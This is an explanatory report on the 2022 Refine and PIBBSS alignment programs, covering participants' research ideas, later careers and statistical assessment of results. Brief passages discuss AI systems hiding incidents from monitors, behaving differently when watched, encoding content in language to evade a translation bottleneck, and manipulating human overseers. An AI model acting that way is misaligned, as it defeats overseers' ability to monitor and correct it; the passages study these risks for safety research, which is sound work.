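The squared distance measures how much the round trip loses, which Bricman called adequacy, a term from machine translation research. D measures how far the translation departs from real human text or brain activity, which he called fluency. The weights a and b set the balance between them.

Either half alone would be useless. A translator could preserve everything by picking two brain states to stand for 0 and 1 and spelling out z in binary, but no human brain works like that. A translator could also produce natural text unrelated to z. A model can score well on both only if human concepts can express what it represents, so training should push it towards such concepts. Developers could also replace z with its back-translation, so that the model would lose whatever the translation lost.

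Bricman thought the version with written text was the most realistic, since people can't read recordings of brain activity. He expected the objection that language models already turn their internal states into text, but nothing prevents them from leaving things out when they do. With a tether, everything that passes the bottleneck would have to go through language.

The translators might still use language as a code. If they swapped "red" and "blue" throughout, the round trip would be perfect. But the text would link blue flowers with romance more often than people do, so the fluency penalty would catch some of this. Bricman suspected that a code natural enough to go unnoticed in every context would amount to a correct translation. He asked readers for a counterexample, but nobody commented.

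He also worried that accurate translations might be too long or too dense to follow, as a modern biochemistry textbook would be for a sixteenth-century scribe. Developers could limit the translations' length and vocabulary, but this would confine the model to ideas people can already think, and competitors would be tempted to remove the limits.

Whether a model needs tethering depends on how close its concepts already are to ours. Researchers in several fields measure this kind of similarity, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes comparisons between languages, between musical cultures, and between the brains of humans and other primates. Some people think different AI models come to share a structure because that structure reflects a basic level of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disputes this, partly because all the data comes from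 human-specific conditions on Earth. If those conditions explain the similarity, models that learn mostly from human writing may need little tethering, but those that learn mostly from their own experience could drift away from human concepts.

In 2023 Bricman proposed testing language models for dangerous knowledge without publishing the correct answers, by storing only a cryptographic hash of each one. This fits the interest in benchmarks he showed at Refine, but he already had a machine-learning background when he arrived and might well have done this work without the program.

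### Chin Ze Shen's engineering approach

In *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, Chin tried applying the safety methods of the oil and gas industry to AI.

These methods rest on an old rule of thumb called Heinrich's law. For every workplace accident that causes a major injury, there are supposedly 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Chin thought the important claim was that reducing harmless near-misses will also reduce serious accidents, and considered the exact numbers unimportant.

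Engineers have several tools for doing this, and Chin suggested a use in AI for most of them.

| Tool | What engineers do with it | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | List the hazards, their causes and consequences, rank them, and assign someone to deal with each | Ask what a model can do, what it can access and how it might fail |
| Bow-tie diagram | Draw the causes of an accident on the left and its effects on the right, with barriers on both sides | Ask whether there is an off switch, and how likely it is to work |
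| Swiss cheese model | Stack several imperfect barriers so that the holes in one are covered by the others | Combine several alignment methods that are each unreliable |
| Change management | Have people from different disciplines review every change for new hazards | Check what more training data or a larger model does to behaviour |
| Hierarchy of controls | Remove a hazard if possible, and otherwise replace it, contain it or protect people from it | If developers can't make a model honest, find other ways to learn what it knows |

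A risk matrix ranks hazards on a grid by likelihood and severity. One reader found it useful for explaining why a sudden jump in AI abilities deserved attention even if it was unlikely, because people could see that the grid has a square for hazards that are both "improbable" and "intolerable". Another reader linked to a safety blogger's criticism of risk matrices, so they have critics within engineering too.

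### Putting the engineering approach through Refine's questions

Chin hoped the post would at least be a productive mistake, so it is a good example for the discussion step in Refine's cycle. The answers that follow are illustrative and do not record what Chin and Shimi discussed.

The approach's main assumption, which Chin stated openly, is that AI abilities grow fairly slowly and accidents worsen gradually, so people have time to learn from them. Shimi called this assumption iteration. The approach also assumes that engineers can list the hazards in advance and that small accidents have the same causes as large ones.

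Heinrich's law is the most interesting part even if the approach fails, because it gives developers something to count. A model that tries and fails to switch off its monitoring has caused a near-miss. Counting has no effect on a hazard like a loose cable, but a model that understood its situation might stop causing small incidents because developers react to them. A falling count could therefore mean that the model had become safer or better at hiding. A participant could research which AI failures have harmless versions with the same cause, and which of those a model could conceal.

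The approach fails most clearly with the stacked barriers. As with Leventov's combined theories, adding more barriers helps only if they fail for unrelated reasons, and a model capable enough to get past one deliberately might get past all of them. Chin recognised that the tools suit predictable systems better than powerful agents.

Under Refine's rules, this idea would probably have stayed open, because a participant could work on the question about near-misses. Researchers could start by comparing how often existing models misbehave when they appear to detect that someone is watching and when they do not.

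Chin was also joining an old argument about whether AI safety should learn from other fields' safety practices. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes a 2021 tweet by Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who called the rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had made. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complained that attention was moving from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe. They wanted it to move back to safe use, which fits Chin's emphasis on barriers around a model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using engineering theories of risk. Among other things, they wanted designers to work out what their benchmarks can't measure, a gap that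 a hazard list also has.

Chin's later Refine posts were easier to apply. In *Embedding safety in ML development*, Chin proposed that developers consider three things that make an AI system dangerous: how misaligned it is, how strongly it optimises, and how much influence it has. Chin did not claim that these ideas were new. Chin's long reaction to Dan Hendrycks's ML Safety Course got 50 points, and the November post, a guide to the field for newcomers, got 42.

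Chin later worked on technical standards for AI, and in 2024 co-wrote a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and measures for managing them. Of the five participants' later careers, Chin's follows most directly from a Refine post. Chin's expertise in process safety came from the oil and gas industry, but Refine provided the time to connect it with AI and a reason to write about it.

### Tamsin Leake's formal goals

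Leake, by contrast, thought a solution needed a goal written entirely in mathematics, so that even an extremely capable AI could pursue it safely.

On the first blog-post day, Leake published her "insulated goal-program" idea, which splits alignment into building a very intelligent AI whose only goal is to run a certain program, and writing that program so that running it produces something good. Normally a goal has to withstand a powerful system looking for loopholes in it, but Leake thought this AI would have no reason to alter the program, because running variants of it would waste computing power. If the program were also fully deterministic, nothing the AI did could change its result.

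The drawback is that the AI would turn everything, including the Earth, into computers for running the program. Leake accepted this and hoped that people, or at least their values, would survive inside the program. It might contain a simulated world, or simulated researchers with as much time as they needed to solve alignment.

One reader replied that the idea had been around for some time under the name "indirect normativity" and had several gaps. Nobody knew how to write the program, and the obvious thing to put in it, a digital copy of a human mind, would probably not exist before very capable AI did. Nobody knew how to give an AI the goal of running the program either. Another reader replied to the last point that Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory already allowed, at least roughly, for goals about which programs should run. A week later Leake published an explanation of Kosoy's own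 alignment proposal.

In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit research group, to pursue this approach. Its main project was QACI, which according to *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set out the mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

1. Someone stores a question on a computer as a string of bits, works on it for a while, and stores an answer.
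2. A formula picks out those two strings within a mathematical model of the whole physical world.
3. The formula then defines what the answer would have been if the computer had held a different question of the same length.
4. The different question asks for a good way of scoring actions. The AI treats the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every action a score, and looks for an action that scores highly.

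The AI would never need its own concept of "good", because the person answering the imagined question would supply one. That person could also ask further questions in the same way, allowing far more thinking than one person could do in the time available.

Picking out the strings is the hardest step. A model of the world contains no label marking the question, and one could write a program to find almost any string almost anywhere. Leake and Persson gave more weight to simple and fast ways of finding the question. They also preferred the closest matching moment in time, in case an adversary planted a copy of the question elsewhere to take over the answer. The answer would carry a signature that the AI should be unable to compute.

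Few people seem to have followed all of this. One reader made flashcards to help others learn the notation, and someone told the reader that the cards were easier to understand than the post. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists no published criticism of QACI, probably because few people were reading closely. It lists one piece of work from that year and $55,000 in announced funding for 2023–24, compared with $1.7 million for the theory work of the Alignment Research Center.

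Leake announced the group in *Orthogonal*, where she wrote that she expected significant progress within "months to years". In March 2026, her Alignment Forum profile still described her as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research, though it may have been out of date.

QACI keeps the structure of the August post, which pairs a formal goal with an AI that pursues it. This makes it the clearest case of a Refine idea becoming an organisation's agenda. However, Leake published the original idea after only a week at Refine, so she had probably done much of the thinking before she arrived. The program gave her time and critical readers. Her announcement also shows Conjecture's influence, because she recommended the company's policy on keeping risky research private as a model.

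### Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's unwritten posts

Gietelink Oldenziel, whose interests were mainly mathematical, had more ideas than finished drafts. Shimi suggested publishing the ideas as a list, and *All the posts I will never write* briefly summarizes each one. It scored 53 points, and one reader called it a great format for a post.

Some entries are jokes, but others contain an argument. He suggested that many sudden jumps in ability happen when a process with many steps becomes slightly more reliable. If each of n steps works with probability p, the whole process works with probability pⁿ. With 100 steps, the results are:

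| Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole process works |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the final results would think a new ability had appeared suddenly, although each step had improved only a little. He thought this might apply to planning, cultural transmission and the origin of life. It is also a reason to measure an AI system's error rate at each step instead of waiting to see whether it can finish a long task.

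Another entry compares some problems to a squishy gel toy, which bulges out somewhere else when squeezed. A direct attack on such a problem seems to make progress but only moves the difficulty. He suspected that alignment was such a problem. He also proposed a mathematical definition of a productive mistake, based on how much an observation changes someone's beliefs.

Publishing rough ideas brought quick corrections. He had written that all organisms rot, and that life deals with this through death and reproduction. One reader objected that the cells producing eggs and sperm do not rot. Another replied that they do, but that reproduction and selection remove the damage faster than it builds up. A reader of his entry about rational people who disagree thought he was neglecting ordinary cases, such as when someone resolves a disagreement rationally by asking a partner what there is for dinner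 and believing the answer.

In September he published more short notes instead of a finished post. In 2023 he co-founded Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how a neural network's abilities develop during training. He also helped organise the Iliad events, which bring mathematicians together to work on alignment. By 2026 Iliad had run a research residency jointly with PIBBSS.

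Singular learning theory does not appear in his August list, so nothing in the posts suggests that Timaeus's agenda began at Refine. He thought that being around other alignment researchers helped him write, and the people he met may have mattered more to his career than the ideas he published there.

### Linda Linsefors and the work that posts do not show

Linsefors published one post, on how she thinks about alignment. It got 31 points and 11 comments, more comments than any other participant's post. She also helped other people with their work, and Bricman thanked her for discussions that inspired his benchmarking post.

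In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, Shimi mentioned that one participant was trying out a supporting role. This was presumably Linsefors, since the other four all published something for that round. Counting posts therefore leaves out most of what she did at Refine.

She had been involved in AI Safety Camp since helping to start it in 2018, four years before Refine, and later returned to organising it. Refine may have helped her decide between research and supporting other researchers, but it doesn't account for her earlier work on the camp.

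## What the PIBBSS fellows produced

The 20 PIBBSS fellows worked on 18 projects over twelve weeks, but published much less than Refine's five participants, who wrote 26 posts in about three months. In *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, published that December, the organisers grouped the projects by area and judged how each area had gone, but did not describe individual projects in detail. A few fellows published their work during the summer, and others became known for later work.

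### Eighteen projects in six areas

The organisers' numbers of fellows are approximate for the first four areas in the table.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | What agency, optimisation and cognition are |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | How adaptive behaviour arises in systems of many types and sizes |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | How minds work, and whether a digital mind could matter morally |
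| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Interpretability, deception by AI systems, how systems could learn what people value |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | How AI affects what people know and believe |
| Applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Experiments and engineering with machine-learning systems |

Eleven of the 20 fellows worked on agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds, which all study the general properties of intelligent systems. The organisers hoped that clearer concepts would show which kinds of agency developers should aim for, such as corrigibility, and which they should avoid, such as power seeking. They also thought that work on complex systems could inform AI governance.

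The ethics projects were an odd fit for a program that looked for neglected questions, because many researchers outside alignment already worked on the ethics of machine learning. The organisers thought philosophers could still raise questions others had missed, and they valued well-argued disagreement about AI risk. They worried that applied work was open to "safety-washing", where people present research that mainly makes AI more capable as safety research, but they thought the two fellows doing applied work understood this danger.

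### Why machine learning was the hardest place to take an idea

Fellows made the most consistent progress on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds. They had the most trouble with the foundations of prosaic alignment, where they tried to apply cognitive science, evolutionary biology or statistical mechanics to neural networks.

Progress in the three conceptual areas was only relatively consistent, with about half of the nine projects gaining momentum. The organisers gave no comparable figure for the five projects on prosaic foundations, but they reported that progress there varied more and that mentors were less excited about the work afterwards. The prosaic projects that went well mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

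The organisers attributed this to vocabulary. A decision theorist and an agent foundations researcher both talk about beliefs, utilities and choices, and mean nearly the same things by them. They also ask similar questions, so PIBBSS only had to nudge the decision theorist towards the versions that matter for alignment. An evolutionary biologist who studies neural networks has to work out what biological terms could mean in that setting before asking useful questions.

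The proposal about robustness to mutation shows how much work this takes. Biologists can say exactly what a mutation is, but a neural network has at least two possible counterparts to one.

| In an organism | If the genome corresponds to the weights | If the genome corresponds to the training setup |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | A small random change to some weights | A change to a setting, such as the step size in training |
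| Growth from embryo to adult | The calculation that turns an input into an output | The whole of training |
| Fitness | A low loss | Whether developers keep the setup for their next model |
| Robustness | The network's answers barely change | Training still produces a network that behaves the same way |

The two readings lead to different research. Under the reading in the middle column, the biologist would join an existing line of work, because machine-learning researchers already study networks whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Under the other reading, the biologist would train many networks with different settings and compare them. A result about one kind of robustness needn't hold for the other, and neither is quite what the proposal wanted, which was a system that stays correctable. Someone who has trained networks would notice these problems in the first week,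 but someone who hasn't might need the whole summer.

The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is thin. Five projects are too few to separate the effect of knowing machine learning from that of other advantages, such as having thought about alignment for longer. Conceptual projects may also gain momentum more easily because an experiment can't contradict them. A philosopher who draws a new distinction between two kinds of agency has made progress if the mentor finds it helpful, whereas a claim about neural networks may turn out to be false.

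In Nora and Dusan's account of the 2023 fellowship, one fellow reported similar trouble with neuroscience. They had learned that the methods of computational neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one to interpretability, and that some might be of no use for it. The fellow thought one good candidate was an approach that describes the activity of a whole population of neurons as a shape in a high-dimensional space, instead of describing what each neuron does.

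Some of the 2023 fellows avoided the vocabulary problem by studying what language models do rather than what happens inside them. Matthew Lutz, who had studied group behaviour in army ants, tested what groups of language models can do that a single, more powerful model can't. Eleni Angelou tested how easily people can steer a language model with prompts, and later compared the study of models' behaviour with behavioural psychology and the study of their insides with neuroscience. This kind of work takes much less technical knowledge than training a network. AI agents such as those Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 could now also do much of the programming for a biologist, though the biologist would still have to decide what a mutation corresponds to.

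### Being rational and getting results

The organisers singled out three pieces of work they were particularly excited about. Two teams worked on one of these, a "dynamical systems perspective on goal-oriented behavior and relativistic agency". One of the teams posted updates on the Alignment Forum, most likely two posts by Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher on the fellowship, and his collaborators.

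The post from 30 June outlined five possible projects, and the team then made a first attempt at each to find the difficulties. In August, the alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Abram Demski, with Herrmann and a fourth member, Josiah, published *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, on one of these projects. The paper is about how an agent that maximises expected utility is related to one that succeeds in what it does.

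An agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Its beliefs don't have to be true. Someone who takes the shortest route to the coast, unaware that a bridge on it has collapsed, may have chosen perfectly but still won't get there. Decision theorists mostly study how agents choose, but people who worry about advanced AI are worried about systems that achieve their goals. Connecting the two would mean showing when results about ideal choosers apply to systems that actually change the world.

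The team drew on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose version of the theory gives a value to any claim that might be true, including claims about the agent's own actions. In outline, the value of a claim p is

V(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) · V(pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the separate ways in which p could be true. Suppose a die pays its number in dollars. "The die lands even" could be true in three equally likely ways, so it is worth (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 dollars. A reader used the example of an even throw to question a formula in the post, which seemed to have a conditional probability the wrong way round. The probability of "even" given a two is 1, not 1/3, and weights of 1 would make the claim worth 12 dollars, more than the die can pay.

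Success turned out to be hard to define. People often describe an optimiser as something that reliably hits a small target. Probability is the natural measure of a target's size, but a good optimiser makes its target likely, so by that measure the target is no longer small.

If a room has 1,000 equally likely arrangements and ten of them are tidy, the chance of a tidy room without help is 1%. A common measure of optimisation counts how many times the possibilities must be halved to get down to the target, which here is −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If a robot leaves the room tidy 95% of the time, someone who knows about the robot would calculate only −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits, so a more reliable robot gets a lower score.

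One reader of the post suggested using entropy, which measures uncertainty about how the room will end up arranged. In the example, the robot lowers entropy from about 10 bits to about 3.9, and a stronger optimiser produces a larger drop. The team agreed that this was a natural suggestion, but replied that it raised the same question again because it still relied heavily on the idea of a narrow target. Entropy also fails to distinguish a tidy room from one that a flood has emptied, since both outcomes are easy to predict.

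*The ground of optimization*, an earlier essay whose terms Herrmann used in the discussion, starts from physics instead. It defines an optimising system as one that tends towards a certain set of states from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Mathematicians call such a set an attractor. The wider and deeper the bowl, the more robust the system. The definition doesn't depend on any observer's beliefs, but it covers many things that nobody would call agents, including the marble. Comparing the widths of two bowls also requires choosing how to describe the states. That may be part of what the organisers meant by "relativistic" agency, since whether something counts as pursuing a goal then depends partly on the description used.

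Demski published a related idea, "Vingean agency", later in August. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster can't predict the next move but can confidently predict who will win. This suggests another way to recognise an agent, by asking whether we can predict the outcome better from its goal than from guesses about its individual actions. It would also explain the robot, since people who know that it tidies can predict the state of the room without knowing which sock it will pick up first.

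None of these posts offered a solution. The August post listed problems and possible approaches, which is reasonable after seven weeks. It is a fair example of a project close to the fellow's own discipline, since philosophers already argue about Jeffrey's theory and the team did not have to invent its own terms before starting.

### Brains that reward themselves

The organisers also praised a project on "intrinsic reward-shaping in brains", but did not say who had done it or what it had found. The underlying question is well known in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

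An agent learns very slowly if it is rewarded only at the end of a long task, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, easily goes wrong. In an experiment from the 1990s, researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. Because they did not penalise it for riding away, it learned to ride in circles near the start.

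Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to avoid this. They gave every state s a number Φ(s), for example how near it is to the goal, and added to the reward for each step from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number no greater than 1, says how much the system discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the cyclist gains a point for each metre towards the goal and loses one for each metre away. A full circle earns nothing. Ng and his colleagues proved that shaping of this kind never changes which behaviour is best.

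Brains seem to shape their own rewards. Food tastes good long before the body has digested it, and children enjoy playing although the skills they practise may not matter for years. A neuroscientist might find out whether brains use something like Φ or tolerate some riding in circles. Either answer would interest people who design rewards for AI systems. It would also bear on the dispute about ice cream and evolution, because a taste for sugar is a shaped reward.

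### How far an AI system could mislead people

Another favourite examined how robust people are to "being corrupted or mind-hacked by future AI systems". Many alignment proposals depend on human judgement. Christiano's iterated amplification, for example, starts with people deciding what a good answer is. If an AI system can change what those people think, their approval no longer shows that its behaviour is good.

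This is a question for people who study persuasion, addiction or belief. They have plenty of evidence about what advertisers and cults can do, but none about a persuader far more capable than any human, so the project faced the lack of direct access that Shimi described in his essay on epistemological vigilance. The project also had to define which kinds of influence are unacceptable, because teachers change minds on purpose too, and an AI system that was forbidden to influence anyone could not be useful.

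Fellows had kept returning to this at both retreats, when they discussed how to tell help from manipulation. In 2023 another fellow, Erin Cooper, set out to distinguish manipulative communication by a language model from good-faith communication, and to ask when someone would be justified in trusting an AI system. Cooper submitted no written work. The topic interested many fellows but led to little writing, perhaps partly because it is hard to say where persuasion becomes manipulation.

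### Why so little appeared at the time

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the organisers had not linked to the three projects they praised. Another reader guessed that there was nothing to link to yet, and the organisers said this was partly true. Some teams had posted their work, and others had submitted manuscripts to academic venues. Several were still working and wanted to wait until the research was more mature, or to check that publishing would do no harm. Some projects were meant mainly to inform the mentor's research and might never lead to a public result.

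The organisers also left the form and content of publications to fellows and their mentors. They offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with anyone who assessed projects professionally, within limits on what they could share.

They still counted the shortage of output as perhaps the fellowship's main failing. They had expected good research to produce something others could read, and suspected that academic incentives got in the way. Hiring committees in biology or philosophy give credit for journal papers but hardly any for forum posts, so fellows who meant to stay in academia had good reason to save their results for journals. Academic commitments also took up some fellows' time and influenced which topics they chose.

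The LessWrong page on PIBBSS lists six posts from the weeks of the fellowship, three of them written by organisers or mentors. The list probably misses some, since it depends on people labelling their posts, but Refine's participants still published far more. Shimi had made publishing part of Refine's routine, and most of his participants had no academic career to protect.

Waiting for a paper delays feedback, because other researchers can't correct an idea they haven't seen. Herrmann's team got a question about its formula and a suggestion about entropy while it was still deciding what to work on. Academic review does have an advantage for PIBBSS, though, because reviewers usually come from the fellow's own discipline and are better placed than alignment researchers to notice, for example, that an argument misuses evolutionary theory. It would be unfair to judge the fellows by what had appeared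 by December, three months after the program ended, because a philosophy paper can take more than a year to get through review.

### What became of the people and their ideas

Herrmann is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. On *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, the home page of Principles of Intelligence, which now runs the fellowship, he credits his time as a fellow in 2022 with showing him how to connect academic philosophy and AI safety.

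His later research does this quite directly. In 2023 he and the philosopher Ben Levinstein examined methods meant to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model takes a sentence to be true. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to distinguish the model's activity on true sentences from its activity on false ones. The probes did well on simple statements but failed on statements containing "not". They had presumably picked up something that often accompanies truth in their training examples, rather than what the model believes.

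The two philosophers later proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. It should be reasonably accurate, and it should be coherent, so that high confidence in a sentence comes with low confidence in its negation. It should also work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. Coherence is a standard requirement in the theory of rational belief, where the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. In this case, standard philosophical tools did lead to a test that researchers can run on present-day networks, but only after the summer was over.

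Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist, was almost certainly a 2022 fellow too, since he is not among the 2023 fellows and was publishing research at OpenAI by the end of that year. He says on the PIBBSS home page that the fellowship gave him the multidisciplinary environment he needed to move into alignment. At OpenAI he helped study whether a strong model can learn well from the imperfect answers of a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. He then led a study which found that training a model to write mathematical solutions a smaller model could check also made them easier for people to check.

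Kirchner later moved to Anthropic, and he is one of the three named researchers behind the 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers. This work draws little on neuroscience. He mainly brought his general training as a scientist to alignment, which is also useful, but PIBBSS's argument was about principles shared between fields. The fellowship was probably only part of the reason he changed fields, because he was interested in alignment before it began.

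Other former fellows the organisation quotes were in later cohorts. Gabriel Weil, for example, took part in 2023 and wrote the paper on legal liability. He proposed holding AI developers strictly liable for harm, even without proof of negligence, and adding punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure.

The 2022 cohort also tried to interest other scientists in alignment. Three fellows began writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, and one helped organise a workshop at the 2023 conference on artificial life. Researchers in artificial life study living systems by building simulations, robots and other imitations of them, so they already ask how goal-directed behaviour arises from simple parts.

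The workshop took place in Sapporo and online on 28 July 2023. Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex and Rory Greig of DeepMind organised it, and a special session at the same conference invited papers on topics such as how to detect agents and how training shapes their goals. John Wentworth gave his talk *AI Would Be a Lot Less Alarming If We Understood Agents* there. He said it was meant to "nerd-snipe" the audience, or show them a problem so interesting that they couldn't help working on it. PIBBSS had paired individual outside researchers with mentors the previous summer, whereas Wentworth had about 20 minutes to present his questions to a room full of outside researchers.

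## Judging whether the programs worked

Conjecture and Adam Shimi publicly assessed Refine in late November 2022, a few weeks after it ended, and the PIBBSS organisers assessed their fellowship in December. Shimi concluded that none of Refine's five participants had reached the program's goal. The PIBBSS organisers thought their fellowship was worth repeating. The two assessments addressed different questions, and both relied on small numbers and mostly on the organisers' own impressions.

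### What the organisers counted

The PIBBSS organisers estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They judged that 12 fellows had benefited significantly compared with what would have happened without the fellowship. They also counted three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey called the fellowship an equal or better use of their time. The organisers had only early evidence that the fellowship had lastingly changed what fellows worked on, and said it was largely too soon to tell.

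Shimi judged Refine only by whether each participant had become a conceptual researcher with a radically different agenda, and in *What I Learned Running Refine* he gave the result as 0/5. He described where the five stood without matching the descriptions to names.

| Participants | Situation after the program |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pursuing their own research bets, which were not radically different from established approaches |
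| 1 | Still building a research bet |
| 1 | Had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of bringing people, money and institutions into a field |
| 1 | Wanted to build up skills before working on alignment directly |

In an exit survey, the same five people all said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi thought that all of them had become more productive and that most, if not all, would contribute to the field. According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Refine worked better as field-building than as research, and most participants said they had mainly become more familiar with the field and its hardest problems.

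### Scoring each program by the other's test

The PIBBSS figures include almost any good result, such as new knowledge, a promising project or a useful contact. Refine's figure covers one outcome that is rare even among experienced alignment researchers.

PIBBSS would have scored close to zero on Refine's test because mentors proposed its projects. A fellow could do excellent work all summer and still not have a research agenda of their own.

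Refine did about as well as PIBBSS by the PIBBSS test. Two of Refine's five participants had research bets and a third was building one, so 40% to 60% had arguably made progress on a line of research. The PIBBSS estimate was 6 to 10 out of 20, or 30% to 50%. The groups are too small for the difference to mean anything, and Shimi might not have called all three bets promising.

Another reason the exposure and impact figures favour PIBBSS is that 16 of its 20 fellows had never come across the technical discussions about alignment. The organisers attributed much of the impact they claimed to this lack of exposure. Four of Refine's five participants had already thought about alignment at length, so they had less to gain on this measure however good the program was.

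One person who had talked to Shimi about Refine thought his test was too harsh, arguing that even a program that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction and that most successes would be variations on existing approaches. By that standard, two of the five succeeded. Another person in the same discussion preferred to ask whether established researchers thought the participants were well on their way to promising new directions. That seems a fairer question after three months, but someone other than the organiser has to answer it.

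### What follows from zero out of five

Suppose each participant has the same chance p of ending up with a radically different agenda, and that one person's success does not affect another's. The chance that nobody in a cohort of n people succeeds is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

| True chance of success per person | Chance that none of 5 succeed | Chance that none of 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% |
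| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |
| 45% | 5% | Almost zero |

Statisticians often rule out a success rate only if it would produce a result this poor less than 5% of the time. For a success rate p, the chance of five failures in five is (1 − p)⁵, which equals 0.05 when p is about 45%. Refine's result therefore rules out only success rates above about 45%, which nobody should have expected.

The true rate was probably low. Shimi's list of model researchers named five people "and the others". If there were ten such people in 2022, they were about one in 28 of the 277 technical researchers counted that year. Five researchers picked at random from the whole field would have included none of them about 83% of the time. Shimi chose his participants for their resourcefulness and unusual ideas, which should have improved the odds, but he gave them only three months.

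If one participant in 20 succeeds, an organiser needs 59 participants, or 12 cohorts of Refine's size, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Testing whether a change to the program helped would take more people. If Shimi's ideas for better recruiting and teaching had raised the rate from 5% to 20%, he would have needed roughly 75 people in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

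Shimi's explanations for the failure therefore have to rest on what he saw during the three months. His observations are better evidence than the score because he worked closely with all five and could see which parts of the problem they found hard.

The PIBBSS figures are uncertain for the same reason. If eight of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 19% to 64%. Four of the 14 mentors did not answer the survey. Among those who did, 80% found the fellowship at least as good a use of their time. Across all 14, the share would be 57% if the other four were dissatisfied and 86% if they were satisfied.

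### The missing comparison group

Neither program had a comparison group, so the organisers had to guess what would have happened without the program. Refine's participants made this guess themselves in the leaving survey, but people are likely to think well of something they chose and have just spent three months on. The vast majority of SERI MATS participants also reported a positive experience, as Bergal and colleagues noted in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from January 2022. Praise from participants can't help a funder choose between programs if nearly everyone praises the one they attended.

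Organisers can easily overestimate their influence. Jan Kirchner looks like one of the fellowship's clearest successes, but he was already entering the field. The fund's list of grants includes $10,000 for him in May 2022, a month before the fellowship began, to work on language models as tools for alignment. Shimi acknowledged a similar problem in a footnote to *What I Learned Running Refine*, noting that some of his participants had been working in alignment before they arrived.

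PIBBSS could have used unsuccessful applicants as a comparison group. The organisers interviewed about 40 people and 20 became fellows, so they could have asked the rest a year later what they were working on. The people they turned down were probably weaker candidates on average, which would bias the comparison. Organisers could reduce this bias by choosing at random between applicants they rated about equally.

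Even with a comparison group, only a large effect would be detectable. If 60% of the fellows and 30% of the comparison group were working on alignment a year later, a standard test with 20 people in each group would detect the difference about half the time at best. Several years of results would be more useful, if the organisers asked the same questions each year.

Neither set of organisers reported following up with the people they rejected. A reader asked Shimi whether other programs for conceptual researchers had published statistics, and he knew of none. SERI MATS, later renamed MATS, went on to measure more. In one cohort, former participants gave the newcomers' research plans a median grade of 76 out of 100, and the newcomers reported fewer obstacles to a career in alignment at the end than at the start. These results also lack a comparison group.

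### Organisers and outside judges

The organisers had different incentives when they assessed their own programs. The PIBBSS team was applying for money to run the fellowship again when it published its assessment, so it had something to gain from a good result, though it openly criticised its own shortage of published work. Shimi had already decided to stop running Refine, so he had no reason to make it look better than it was. He might even have found it easier to stop if the program had clearly failed.

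He also worked at a company that held itself to an unusually harsh standard, one that nearly every alignment program of 2022 would have failed. That same week, Conjecture wrote that most of its efforts so far, including its work on interpretability and on theories of language models, had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

Refine had five outside judges: Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth. They were supposed to say, in Conjecture's words, "whether they are excited by the research produced", but none appears to have published a verdict.

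Shimi gave only a short summary of the feedback. Several alignment researchers had told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He mentioned negative feedback in a footnote, and argued that praise counts for more in a field where people are so critical. This is a fair point about any single compliment, but readers can't tell how many comments were positive and how many negative, and the praise he reported was for the participants' understanding rather than their ideas.

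The choice of judges created another difficulty. Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger and Wentworth were four of the five researchers Shimi had named as examples of what he wanted Refine to produce. They were well qualified, but he was hoping for agendas very different from theirs, which they would have found hardest to assess.

### How far experts agree

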